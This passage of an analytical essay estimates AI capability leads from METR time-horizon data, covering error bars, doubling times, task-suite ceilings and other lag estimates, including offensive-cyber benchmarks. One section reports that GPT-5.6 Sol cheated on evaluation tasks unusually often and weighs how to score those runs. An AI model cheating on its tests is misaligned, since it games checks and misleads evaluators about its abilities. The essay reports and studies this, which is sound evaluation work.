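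About two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1.0, so a completely new suite would have changed the gaps between models more. If a horizon behaved like a simple average over tasks, this partial replacement would produce about 60% of the variation that a full replacement would. Scaling up gives an error of roughly one doubling either way, which is close to the row for a correlation of 0.5. With that error, o3's horizon was between 3 and 14 months ahead of R1-0528's. This estimate is based on only five models, and the change of software caused some of the movement, so the true correlation could easily be higher.

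*How to game the METR plot* points out that TH1.0 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that includes o3's horizon, and warns against drawing conclusions from them about the US and China, or open and closed models. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it passed none of the tasks between two and four hours. The warning is fair for any single pair of models, as the range of 3 to 14 months shows. But that range excludes zero, and six Chinese models released over a year all trailed the frontier, which is hard to explain by the small number of tasks.

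The two models share some errors even more fully than they share the choice of tasks. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The lead would not change if both models' horizons moved equally. Random errors in individual human times widen each interval by 14%, which would push the low end of the gap just below zero if the two models' errors were unrelated. But METR uses the same human times for both models, so much of this error should cancel too.

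### What the doubling time adds

The doubling time is also uncertain, with an interval of 129 to 211 days around the TH1.0 figure of 165. For a gap of exactly 1.56 doublings, the ends of that interval give leads of 6.6 and 10.8 months. The horizon errors add much more uncertainty to the lead, so including the doubling-time error widens the range only slightly. If the horizon errors are independent, the lead goes from 8.5 ± 8.0 months to 8.5 ± 8.3 months. If their correlation is 0.5, the uncertainty goes from ± 5.7 to ± 6.1 months.

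For models on TH1.1, the doubling time is 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports from METR's data file. A lead of one doubling is therefore between 3.4 and 5.2 months. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critique by Jonas Moss, uses a different statistical model and gets almost the same doubling time, 4.3 months, with a range from 3.7 to 5.1.

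An error in the doubling time can make a lead longer or shorter but cannot reverse it, and its effect grows with the gap between the two models' horizons. If the error in that gap is one doubling, the doubling time becomes the larger source of uncertainty only once the leader's horizon is nearly thirty times the follower's, and few comparisons of interest have a gap that large.

The interval assumes that one growth rate held for the whole period since 2023. Choosing the wrong period is a worse mistake, since the published doubling times for R1-0528 and o3 range from 109 to 196 days. In Moss's critique, four growth curves fit METR's past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. This has little effect on the gap between two existing models, but it does affect predictions of when the follower will catch up.

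### The winner's curse

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same oil field, the one who overestimates it most tends to win and pay too much. The frontier on METR's chart has a similar bias, because a model is more likely to set the record when its measured time horizon is too high by chance.

Suppose three companies release equally good models in the same month, and METR's interval for each is a factor of two in either direction. On average, the highest of the three measurements will be about 0.43 doublings above the truth, and the middle one will be about right. At 129 days per doubling, the top model will appear about 1.8 months ahead of the runner-up. If half the variance in the errors is common to all three models, the false lead is still about 1.3 months. With more models, the highest measurement would overstate the truth by more.

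The same luck lengthens lags measured by crossing. Suppose a follower with an eight-hour horizon came out today. The first model measured at eight hours or more would be Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with a measured horizon of 12 hours. If its true horizon were seven hours, the frontier would not have reached eight until April, with Claude Mythos Preview, and the follower's lag would be about two months shorter.

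If the winner's curse inflated the horizons of record-setting models, those horizons should tend to fall when measured again. METR measured five 2025 models on both TH1.0 and TH1.1. The horizons of the four that held the record when they came out rose by 26% on average, while that of Claude Opus 4, which never held it, rose by 18%. The record-setters therefore did not fall back relative to Opus 4. But most of the tasks in TH1.0 are also in TH1.1, so a model that got lucky on the first suite would have kept most of that luck on the second. A proper test would need entirely new tasks.

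### Who led in early 2026

Three companies released strong models within about a month of one another in February and March 2026. Metavert gives these figures from METR's file as it stood in October:

| Model | Developer | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 12.0 (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 (27 to 170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 6.4 (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 (52 to 159) |
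| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5.7 (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 (24 to 109) |

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about twice as long as either of the others. Its interval is very lopsided, even on a logarithmic scale, so the low end of each gap has to be calculated from the lower half of the leader's interval and the upper half of the follower's, and the high end from the leader's upper half and the follower's lower half. The gaps below assume 129 days per doubling and independent errors.

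| Comparison | Gap (doublings) | Gap (months) | 95% range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.91 | 3.8 | −2.3 to 14.2 |
| Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.4 | 1.07 | 4.6 | −2.5 to 15.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro over GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 0.7 | −5.1 to 5.9 |

A negative number means that the model listed second was actually ahead. All three ranges include zero, so they do not establish which model was ahead in any pair. Taken at face value, they make it about 90% likely that Opus 4.6 was better than either rival on tasks like METR's, and about 60% likely that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than GPT-5.4. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon is 12% longer than GPT-5.4's.

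A paired comparison might still show that Opus 4.6 is ahead. If its errors had a correlation above about 0.65 with those of the other two models, the ranges for its lead over each would exclude zero. But part of its result looks particular to Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without METR's public tasks. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon stayed the same, Opus 4.6's lead over it would drop from 3.8 months to about three weeks.

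Most of that fall came from the five RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.5 had passed none of its runs on one problem and between a quarter and a half on three others. Opus 4.6 passed every run on three of these four and 86% on the other. Barry thinks these successes are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is good at optimization problems in general. Its lead over its rivals would have been much smaller on a suite with fewer such problems and larger on a suite with more.

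In the last part of the note for METR, Barry applies the correction for errors in the human times to the private tasks alone. This gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve. That is shorter than the uncorrected horizons of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, but it does not show that Opus 4.6 was behind, because the same adjustments would probably shorten the other two horizons as well. Barry finished the note in March, before METR added the other two models to its page in April.

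The growth trend also suggests that 12 hours is somewhat high. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. At 129 days per doubling, a model on trend would have had a horizon of about 7.4 hours by then. A frontier model can beat the trend, but when a noisy measurement is this far above the expected value, the best guess is between the two.

At 80% reliability the order changes, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 90 minutes and Opus 4.6 second at 70 minutes. Opus 4.6's fitted curve is the flattest of the three, which lengthens its 50% horizon and shortens its 80% horizon. Barry found that using the same steepness for all models predicts better. With that change, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would be about 8 hours 20 minutes before any correction for human times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's would probably rise because its own curve is the steepest.

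METR's data therefore support the weak claim that Opus 4.6 was probably the best of the three at long software tasks, with a lead of anywhere from zero to several months. The data do separate models released further apart. On TH1.1, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes (74 to 201) before METR's March correction. Opus 4.6 came out ten months later, and its horizon is 2.6 doublings longer, with a range of 1.2 to 5.0 even if the errors are independent.

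### The March 2026 correction

METR first reported Opus 4.6's horizon as 14.5 hours. On 3 March 2026, less than two weeks later, it corrected the figure to 12.0 hours because of a mistake in how its software fitted the curves. The software was supposed to find the curve that made a model's passes and failures most probable, but it also penalized steep curves. This technique, called regularization, is used to keep estimates from becoming extreme, and it made every curve slightly too flat.

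The mistake flattened the curve, which tends to lengthen the 50% horizon of a strong model and shorten that of a weak one, so it exaggerated the gap between them. Correcting it shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by 0.27 doublings, which cut about 35 days from its lead over any older model whose horizon barely changed.

METR's confidence intervals are not designed to reflect flaws in the fitting software. Resampling shows how much the horizon depends on the particular tasks and runs. But every resampled suite goes through the same software, so a flaw affects every result in the same direction.

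The choice of curve also matters, even when nobody has made a mistake. Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's curve, and the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. That is 0.58 doublings, or two and a half months of lead. Most other models were less sensitive. The disagreement is greatest for the leader, whose horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Pairing the tasks would not remove this disagreement.

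### Scaffolds and token budgets

A scaffold can affect one model more than another, so its effect does not cancel out either. When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, o3's horizon on the TH1.0 tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The gap widened from 0.38 doublings to 1.07. At 165 days per doubling, Sonnet 4.5 was two months ahead of o3 under Vivaria and almost six months ahead under Inspect.

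Some of that is chance, because METR ran the models separately in each system. On the TH1.1 suite, where the two systems gave similar results, o3's gap to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.05 doublings in Vivaria and 1.06 in Inspect. METR has also tested models in Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models, and found no significant differences from its own scaffolds. The scaffold probably changes most leads less than the choice of tasks does, though it can change a particular lead by months.

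Token budgets seem to matter even less. For the June 2025 evaluations, METR plotted each model's horizon against the number of tokens it had used, and only Qwen2.5-72B seemed likely to gain much from a larger budget. A shortage of tokens is therefore unlikely to explain much of R1-0528's gap to o3.

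## What happens when the leading model outgrows the tasks

To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. For a model with a one-hour horizon, TH1.1 has plenty of both. By the spring of 2026, the strongest models were passing most of the suite, so few failures remained to show where their success rate fell to 50%. The same problem affects any measurement of how far one of these models is ahead of another, however well METR has measured the model behind.

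### Why the upper bound runs away

When a model rarely fails, METR's curve crosses 50% at a length where the suite has few or no tasks, so the horizon is extrapolated from shorter tasks. Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks, and the curve runs exactly through those two points. The log odds fall from 2.20 to 0.85 over three doublings of task length, or 0.45 per doubling. At that rate they reach zero after another 1.9 doublings, which puts the 50% horizon at about 30 hours, roughly the length of the longest task in TH1.1.

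The next table keeps the 90% at one hour and changes only the success rate at eight hours.

| Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 18 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 30 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 64 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 280 | 8.0 |

If the leading model's success rate on tasks of eight hours or more rises from 65% to 75%, its 50% horizon becomes 3.5 times as long. At 129 days per doubling, that adds 7.7 months to its lead over any follower. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of that length, so the increase amounts to about three tasks.

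The error is also much larger upwards than downwards. If the success rate at eight hours is 70%, lowering it by five points shortens the horizon by 12 hours, while raising it by five points lengthens it by 34. Extra successes raise the curve at eight hours and flatten it, and both changes make it cross 50% at a longer task length. A model that passed 90% at both lengths would have a flat curve and no 50% horizon.

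METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling the tasks at random. Some samples contain few of the long tasks that the model failed, and these samples produce very long horizons that set the upper end of the interval. The lower end moves less because every sample contains many shorter tasks that the model passed.

Resampling both models on the same draws would not help much here. A draw without the hardest tasks can double the leader's horizon and leave the follower's almost unchanged, because the follower's curve crosses 50% in the middle of the suite. The 80% horizon is more stable. In the table it grows by a factor of only 1.6 between 65% and 75% success, because the suite contains tasks around the crossing point. A lead measured at 80% therefore stays usable for somewhat longer, although a few careless failures on easy tasks can distort it.

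### Claude Mythos Preview reaches the limit

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and METR added an early version to its results on 8 May. METR estimated that version's horizon at about 17 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The same day, METR added a notice to its chart that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR called measurements in that range "unstable and less meaningful" than those where it has more tasks. At six runs per task, a model gets about 30 runs on these five tasks, but its runs on one task usually all succeed or all fail, so they provide little more information than a single run per task would.

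TH1.1 was supposed to keep leading models from outgrowing the tasks. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took METR's contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report, and TH1.1 added longer ones. It came out in January, and frontier models had outgrown it by early May.

The interval for Mythos Preview was too wide to settle even fairly coarse questions. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The interval extends beyond that range at both ends, so in May the measurement was compatible with the frontier being either well short of the forecast for December or already past it.

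Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is shorter than Mythos Preview's, but Cotra gives it a higher upper bound, 66 hours compared with 55. For horizons this long, the upper bound seems to depend more on which few long tasks a model happened to fail than on how capable it is.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and three ways of scoring cheating

Seven weeks later, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out to depend on a decision about scoring as well. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. METR published three estimates from the same runs:

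- about 11.3 hours (5 to 40) if runs with cheating count as failures, which is METR's usual rule;
- about 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if METR discards those runs;
- over 270 hours if they count as successes.

The upper bound of 11,400 hours is between five and six years of full-time work. It is so high because the model cheated on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and discarding those runs left no data for them. The remaining tasks are mostly shorter and the model passed many of them, so the curve is nearly flat and crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite.

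Each rule for scoring runs where the model cheated assumes something about how it would have done without cheating. Counting those runs as failures assumes that it could not have done any of the tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have done all of them. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on those runs as on similar runs where it did not cheat, which is too generous if models cheat mostly when they are stuck.

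The figures below show how this affects a lead, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a fixed follower. Its TH1.1 horizon is 6.4 hours, which the figures treat as exact. They convert each gap in horizon to time at 129 days per doubling.

| Leader | Horizon (hours) | Gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro (months) | Gap at the ends of the leader's interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17 | 6.0 | 1.7 to 13.2 |
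| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | 11.3 | 3.5 | −1.5 to 11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 | 14.7 | 4.3 to 45.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as success | over 270 | over 22.9 | none published |

GPT-5.6 Sol came out about four months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the usual rule, its gap is 3.5 months, roughly what four months of ordinary progress would produce. Counting cheating as success widens the gap by more than 19 months, which puts the model more than a year and a half ahead of ordinary progress.

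Which company was ahead also depends on the rule. Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out. That would put Anthropic's Mythos ahead by 0.6 doublings, or two and a half months. Discarding the cheating runs puts OpenAI's model ahead by nearly nine months, and counting them as successes puts it ahead by about 17 months.

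Applying the same rule to both models does not cancel out the problem, because models cheat at different rates. METR adds that the rate can also depend on the scaffold's instructions and the task's exact wording, so two tests of the same model could give different amounts of cheating.

METR trusted none of the three figures, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR's judgement seems reasonable, but the time horizon contributed almost nothing to it, so anyone who wanted to know how far ahead GPT-5.6 Sol was in June 2026 had to look at other evidence.

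### How a ceiling makes a follower seem to catch up

A very large upper bound on the leading model's time horizon makes its lead look larger and less certain. The lead can also look smaller than it is if people treat the longest horizon the task suite can measure as the model's real horizon.

Suppose a task suite can't measure horizons longer than 16 hours. The leading model has a horizon of 16 hours and the follower 4 hours, so the leader is two doublings ahead. Both horizons double every 129 days, which makes the lead about eight and a half months. After one doubling, the leader is at 32 hours and the follower at 8, but the chart still shows the leader at 16, so the gap appears to have halved. After another, the leader is at 64 hours and the follower at 16, and the two appear equal. The measured lead has fallen to zero, although the real lead is still eight and a half months.

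Counting cheating as failure can have a similar effect. If stronger models find more ways to cheat, the rule lowers their measured horizons, and a follower that cheats less narrows the gap without getting better at the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon under this rule is 11.3 hours, slightly shorter than the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, which was released more than four months earlier. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the frontier had not moved since February.

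The crossing method still works when the leading model is above the ceiling, as long as the follower is below it, because it needs only the date when the frontier passed the follower's horizon. If a model with a TH1.1 horizon of ten hours came out in early December 2026, its lag would be ten months, counted from Opus 4.6 in February, regardless of GPT-5.6 Sol's true horizon.

Once a follower's time horizon reaches 16 hours, the crossing method gives only an upper limit on how far behind it is. The frontier reached 16 hours with Mythos Preview in April, so a follower released in early December with a horizon above 16 hours would be at most about eight months behind. It could also be level with the leader, and TH1.1 could not distinguish the two cases.

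### The November 2026 suite

METR introduced TH2 on 20 November 2026 to address this problem. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in their title.

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it is well over twice the length at which METR stopped trusting TH1.1.

Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates because its tasks are so long. At METR's usual four attempts per task, timing a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of paid expert work, and timing fifty such tasks would take about four years of one person's working time, even if every attempt succeeded.

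Estimates that are wrong in a consistent way do less damage to a lead than one might expect. People may well underestimate long projects by more than short ones. Suppose that the listed time and the true time are related by

listed time = c · (true time)^k

where c and k are constants. Taking logarithms, every gap measured in doublings of listed time is k times the true gap. The frontier's growth, counted in the same doublings, is also k times its true value, so the measured doubling time is the true one divided by k. The lead in months is the gap times the doubling time, and k drops out. For example, with k = 0.8, a true gap of 2 doublings at 3 months each becomes 1.6 doublings at 3.75 months each, and both give six months.

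This works only if the doubling time comes from the same suite and the distortion is the same at every task length. It would fail if METR had timed people on the short tasks and used estimates for the long ones, because k would then differ between short and long tasks. A leader's horizon of one work week would fall among the estimated tasks and a follower's two-hour horizon among the timed ones, so no single doubling time would be correct for both.

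Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside horizons, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. The plots show whether difficulty for AI still rises steadily with the time tasks take humans. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of horizon diagnostics.

Another appendix describes the modelling method for a separate capability index (MCI). An index can rank models without an hour value for every task, as the ability scores in Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model do, which is useful when most of the hour values are guesses. Index points are not units of time, so converting a gap between models into months requires a record of when earlier frontier models reached each score.

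Once METR tests a model well behind the frontier on TH2, it should again be possible to measure how far behind that model is. TH2 is less likely to separate the leading models from one another. An estimate of "about a work week" is too coarse for that, since it could mean 35 hours or 50 hours, which are 1.9 months apart at 3.6 months per doubling.

Better-reported figures would still have a wide margin of error. In the middle of TH1.1's range, where it has many tasks, the interval for a model like o3 was a factor of about 1.65 in each direction. If TH2 is as precise for week-long horizons, two leading models with independent errors would have to be 3.7 months apart before the data could distinguish them, or 2.6 months apart if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

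The leaders are probably closer than that. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. If METR's tasks favoured one of these two models, a somewhat different mix of tasks might favour the other.

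TH2's tasks will also become too easy to measure the leading model. If the leading time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will go from one work week to four in just over seven months. METR would then need a good number of tasks longer than a month, and the best model would have to fail enough of them to show where its success rate falls to half.

### Work that needs judgment

For the November update, METR also tested models on work relevant to AI research that has no automatic check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

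METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, partly because there are so few of these tasks.

Grades like these are hard to convert into a lead in months. They have no unit to multiply by a doubling time, and the crossing method gives only the date when the frontier moved from one grade to the next. Two leading models with the same grade would count as tied. If the frontier takes a year to go from clearly below the bar to borderline above it, a follower rated clearly below could be anywhere from a few months to several years behind.

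This matters because choosing which experiments to run is a large part of research, and a leading developer could pull further ahead by using its model for research. Earlier in November, METR had published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A three-month lead on checkable tasks helps a developer less if people still have to make all the decisions about what to work on. If the developer's model is also better at making those decisions, METR's horizons would understate its advantage.

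Models do worse outside METR's suite even on work that resembles its tasks. In the same week as the update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its own employees gave them than on METR's original ones. In a calculation Faisal describes, the author and investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as high.

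If real work shortened every model's horizon by the same factor, the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same. The factors of 33 and 41 differ by about 0.3 doublings, or roughly a month at the TH2 rate. But the two companies' employees assign different work, so some or all of that month could come from differences in the tasks. For the same reason, horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google do not show that OpenAI was ahead.

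## Whether horizon gaps agree with other estimates of the lead

METR's horizons put Kimi K2 Thinking a little over eight months behind the frontier in November 2025. Other estimates, most of them from 2026, put the best Chinese or open-weight models six weeks to ten months behind. Much of this spread comes from comparing different models on different dates. Seven followers have both a METR horizon and a score on Epoch AI's general index. For the five released in 2025, the two measures give average lags within half a month of each other, although their lags for a single model can differ by almost two months. Nobody can repeat the comparison for 2026, because METR has published no horizon for a Chinese or open-weight model since Kimi K2 Thinking.

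### Time horizons for hacking tasks

METR's method also works on other people's tasks, and researchers have taken it furthest in offensive cybersecurity (breaking into computer systems). Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied it to five hacking benchmarks. The best models had a horizon of about six minutes, when METR's estimate for o3 was an hour and a half. Peters thought the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could explain much of the difference, because many of them were anchored to one set of times.

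That work led to Lyptus Research, which Peters describes as a not-for-profit AI safety group based in Australia. Lyptus published a larger study in 2026, and Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 452*. Ten professional hackers calibrated the human times for the study's 291 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.2 hours and GPT-5.3-Codex 3.1 hours. GLM-5, an open-weight model from Zhipu, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

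Opus 4.6's hacking horizon is about a quarter of its software horizon, which METR estimates at 12 hours. If that ratio were the same for every model, it would not affect the lead, but the lead also depends on how fast the frontier moves. Lyptus found that hacking horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, while METR's TH1.1 software horizons doubled every 89 days over the same period. A follower one doubling behind would therefore be nearly six months behind in hacking and about three months behind in software.

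The lag for GLM-5 and the doubling time are both 5.7 months, which may be a coincidence. The lag cannot come from plain crossing, because GLM-5 came out in early 2026, 5.7 months earlier falls between July and October 2025, and Lyptus tested no closed models released in those months. Lyptus presumably measured the lag against a fitted trend. If so, GLM-5 was about one doubling below the trend line, and further below Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both above the line.

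These horizons depend heavily on the token budget. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised its budget from two million to ten million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate, which is longer than GLM-5's lag. A comparison is fair only if both models get the same budget, and even then the lag could depend on the budget if one model makes better use of extra tokens.

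The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures its own cyber time horizons at 80% reliability, capping each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used estimated times for the rest. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, down from 8 months in its November estimate. Leaving out any single model gives a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

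AISI also calculated that METR's 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Horizons therefore double at about the same rate on both sets of tasks, which supports using METR's growth rate for hacking. The two rates may not stay this close, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded AISI's trend. Mythos Preview also solved all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so AISI's suite, like TH1.1, has too few hard tasks. AISI has not used these horizons to estimate how far any follower is behind.

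### Lags from ordinary test scores

A May 2026 analysis on LessWrong applied a version of the crossing method to 17 benchmarks. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model reached each one. For example, DeepSeek-R1 reached several thresholds in January 2025 that o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier. After smoothing about 110 such lags over time, the analysis estimated that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

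METR's horizons are one of the eight private benchmarks in that analysis, with thresholds in minutes. Kimi K2 Thinking was the first open-weight model to reach 50 minutes, 8.4 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That gap fits the range from the private benchmarks. But METR has measured no open-weight model since, so its timeline stops in November 2025, and the estimated gap of 8 to 10 months for spring 2026 comes almost entirely from the other private benchmarks.

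The threshold method can give a longer lag than comparing final scores would. When a new open-weight model passes several thresholds at once, each one counts, including low ones that closed models passed long before. This gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 a lag of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, although the model was not ten months behind. The analysis also involved many judgement calls about missing models, most of them made by Claude Opus 4.7, which the authors overruled in some cases.

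AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the closed models they most resemble. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the usual amount, did not change which closed models matched them.

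AISI also ran both models on long simulated attacks. In one called "The Last Ones", a model has to take 32 steps in a row to break through a company's network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its day. AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months therefore leaves out V4-Pro's result on long attacks, where it lagged by more than seven months. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

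CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government report from the same month, puts the model's overall capabilities at about the level of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its hacking at the level of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI used an item-response model to combine its benchmark results. It also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced some of the developer's published scores, which makes a hosting fault unlikely. CAISI and AISI used different hacking tasks, so it is reassuring that both matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6.

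Epoch AI estimates how far the best open-weight models lag the frontier on its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it put them three months behind on average, and in May 2026 it put them four months behind since January, with a gap of 8 points. Epoch AI also estimated that the frontier gained about 15 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025, and at that rate an 8-point gap is a lag of more than six months. The two lags probably differ for the same reason that trend conversion and crossing give different results. A leap by the leader immediately widens the gap in points, but it does not change when the frontier was at the follower's level.

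For hacking, Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. This figure measures a leading model's jump over the trend, not how far open-weight models lag behind.

The newest Chinese model in any of these estimates is Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measures its lag behind the American frontier on two general indices. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and 5.3 months behind on the ECI, where scaling01 calculated a preliminary score from the first few results. The model, the date and the definition of a lag were the same, so the choice of index alone made the lag three and a half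 times as long.

### The estimates side by side

The table lists the estimates by date. "Closest match" means the age of the closed model whose results most resemble the follower's.

| Source | Date | Follower and leader | Tasks | How the lag is defined | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open against closed | General index (ECI) | Average over time | 3 |
| METR's horizons | November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking against US frontier | Software, mostly private | Crossing, with a line between models | 8.3 |
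| Lyptus, in Clark | Early 2026 | GLM-5 against closed frontier | Hacking | Horizon, probably against a trend | 5.7 |
| 17-benchmark analysis | May 2026 | Open against closed | Private tests | Score thresholds | 8–10 |
| 17-benchmark analysis | May 2026 | Open against closed | Public tests | Score thresholds | 4–6 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open against closed | General index (ECI) | Average over time | 4 |
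| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed | Short hacking tasks | Closest match | 4–5 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against closed | Long simulated attacks | Closest match | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against US frontier | Software, science, maths, hacking | Closest match | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against US frontier | Hacking | Closest match | 4 |
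| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 against US frontier | Artificial Analysis index | Crossing, with a line | 1.5 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 against US frontier | General index (ECI) | Crossing, with a line | 5.3 |

### Why the estimates differ

Whether developers could see the test seems to matter most. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag is nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. The analysis suggests that developers of open-weight models may leave some benchmark questions in their training data or train with the benchmarks in mind. CAISI found a similar contrast for GLM-5.2, which scored 75% against GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but 42% against 78% on PortBench, a private test in which models translate programs from one language to another.

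Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was less than three weeks old at the time, so this would mean GLM-5.2 was hardly behind. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which means a lag of more than four months in that kind of software work.

Private benchmarks can also favour the leaders. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and the makers of ARC-AGI have to send its puzzles to closed models over the internet, so some of them may have leaked. If this helped closed models reach their thresholds earlier, the estimated lead of 8 to 10 months is too long. METR's suite has a milder version of both problems, since about 15% of its tasks are public.

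Longer tasks seem to produce longer lags. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost seven on the long attacks. On "The Last Ones" it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost its way in a long task. If it lost its way, METR's horizons should also give longer lags than a benchmark of short questions does, because they too depend on staying on track through long tasks.

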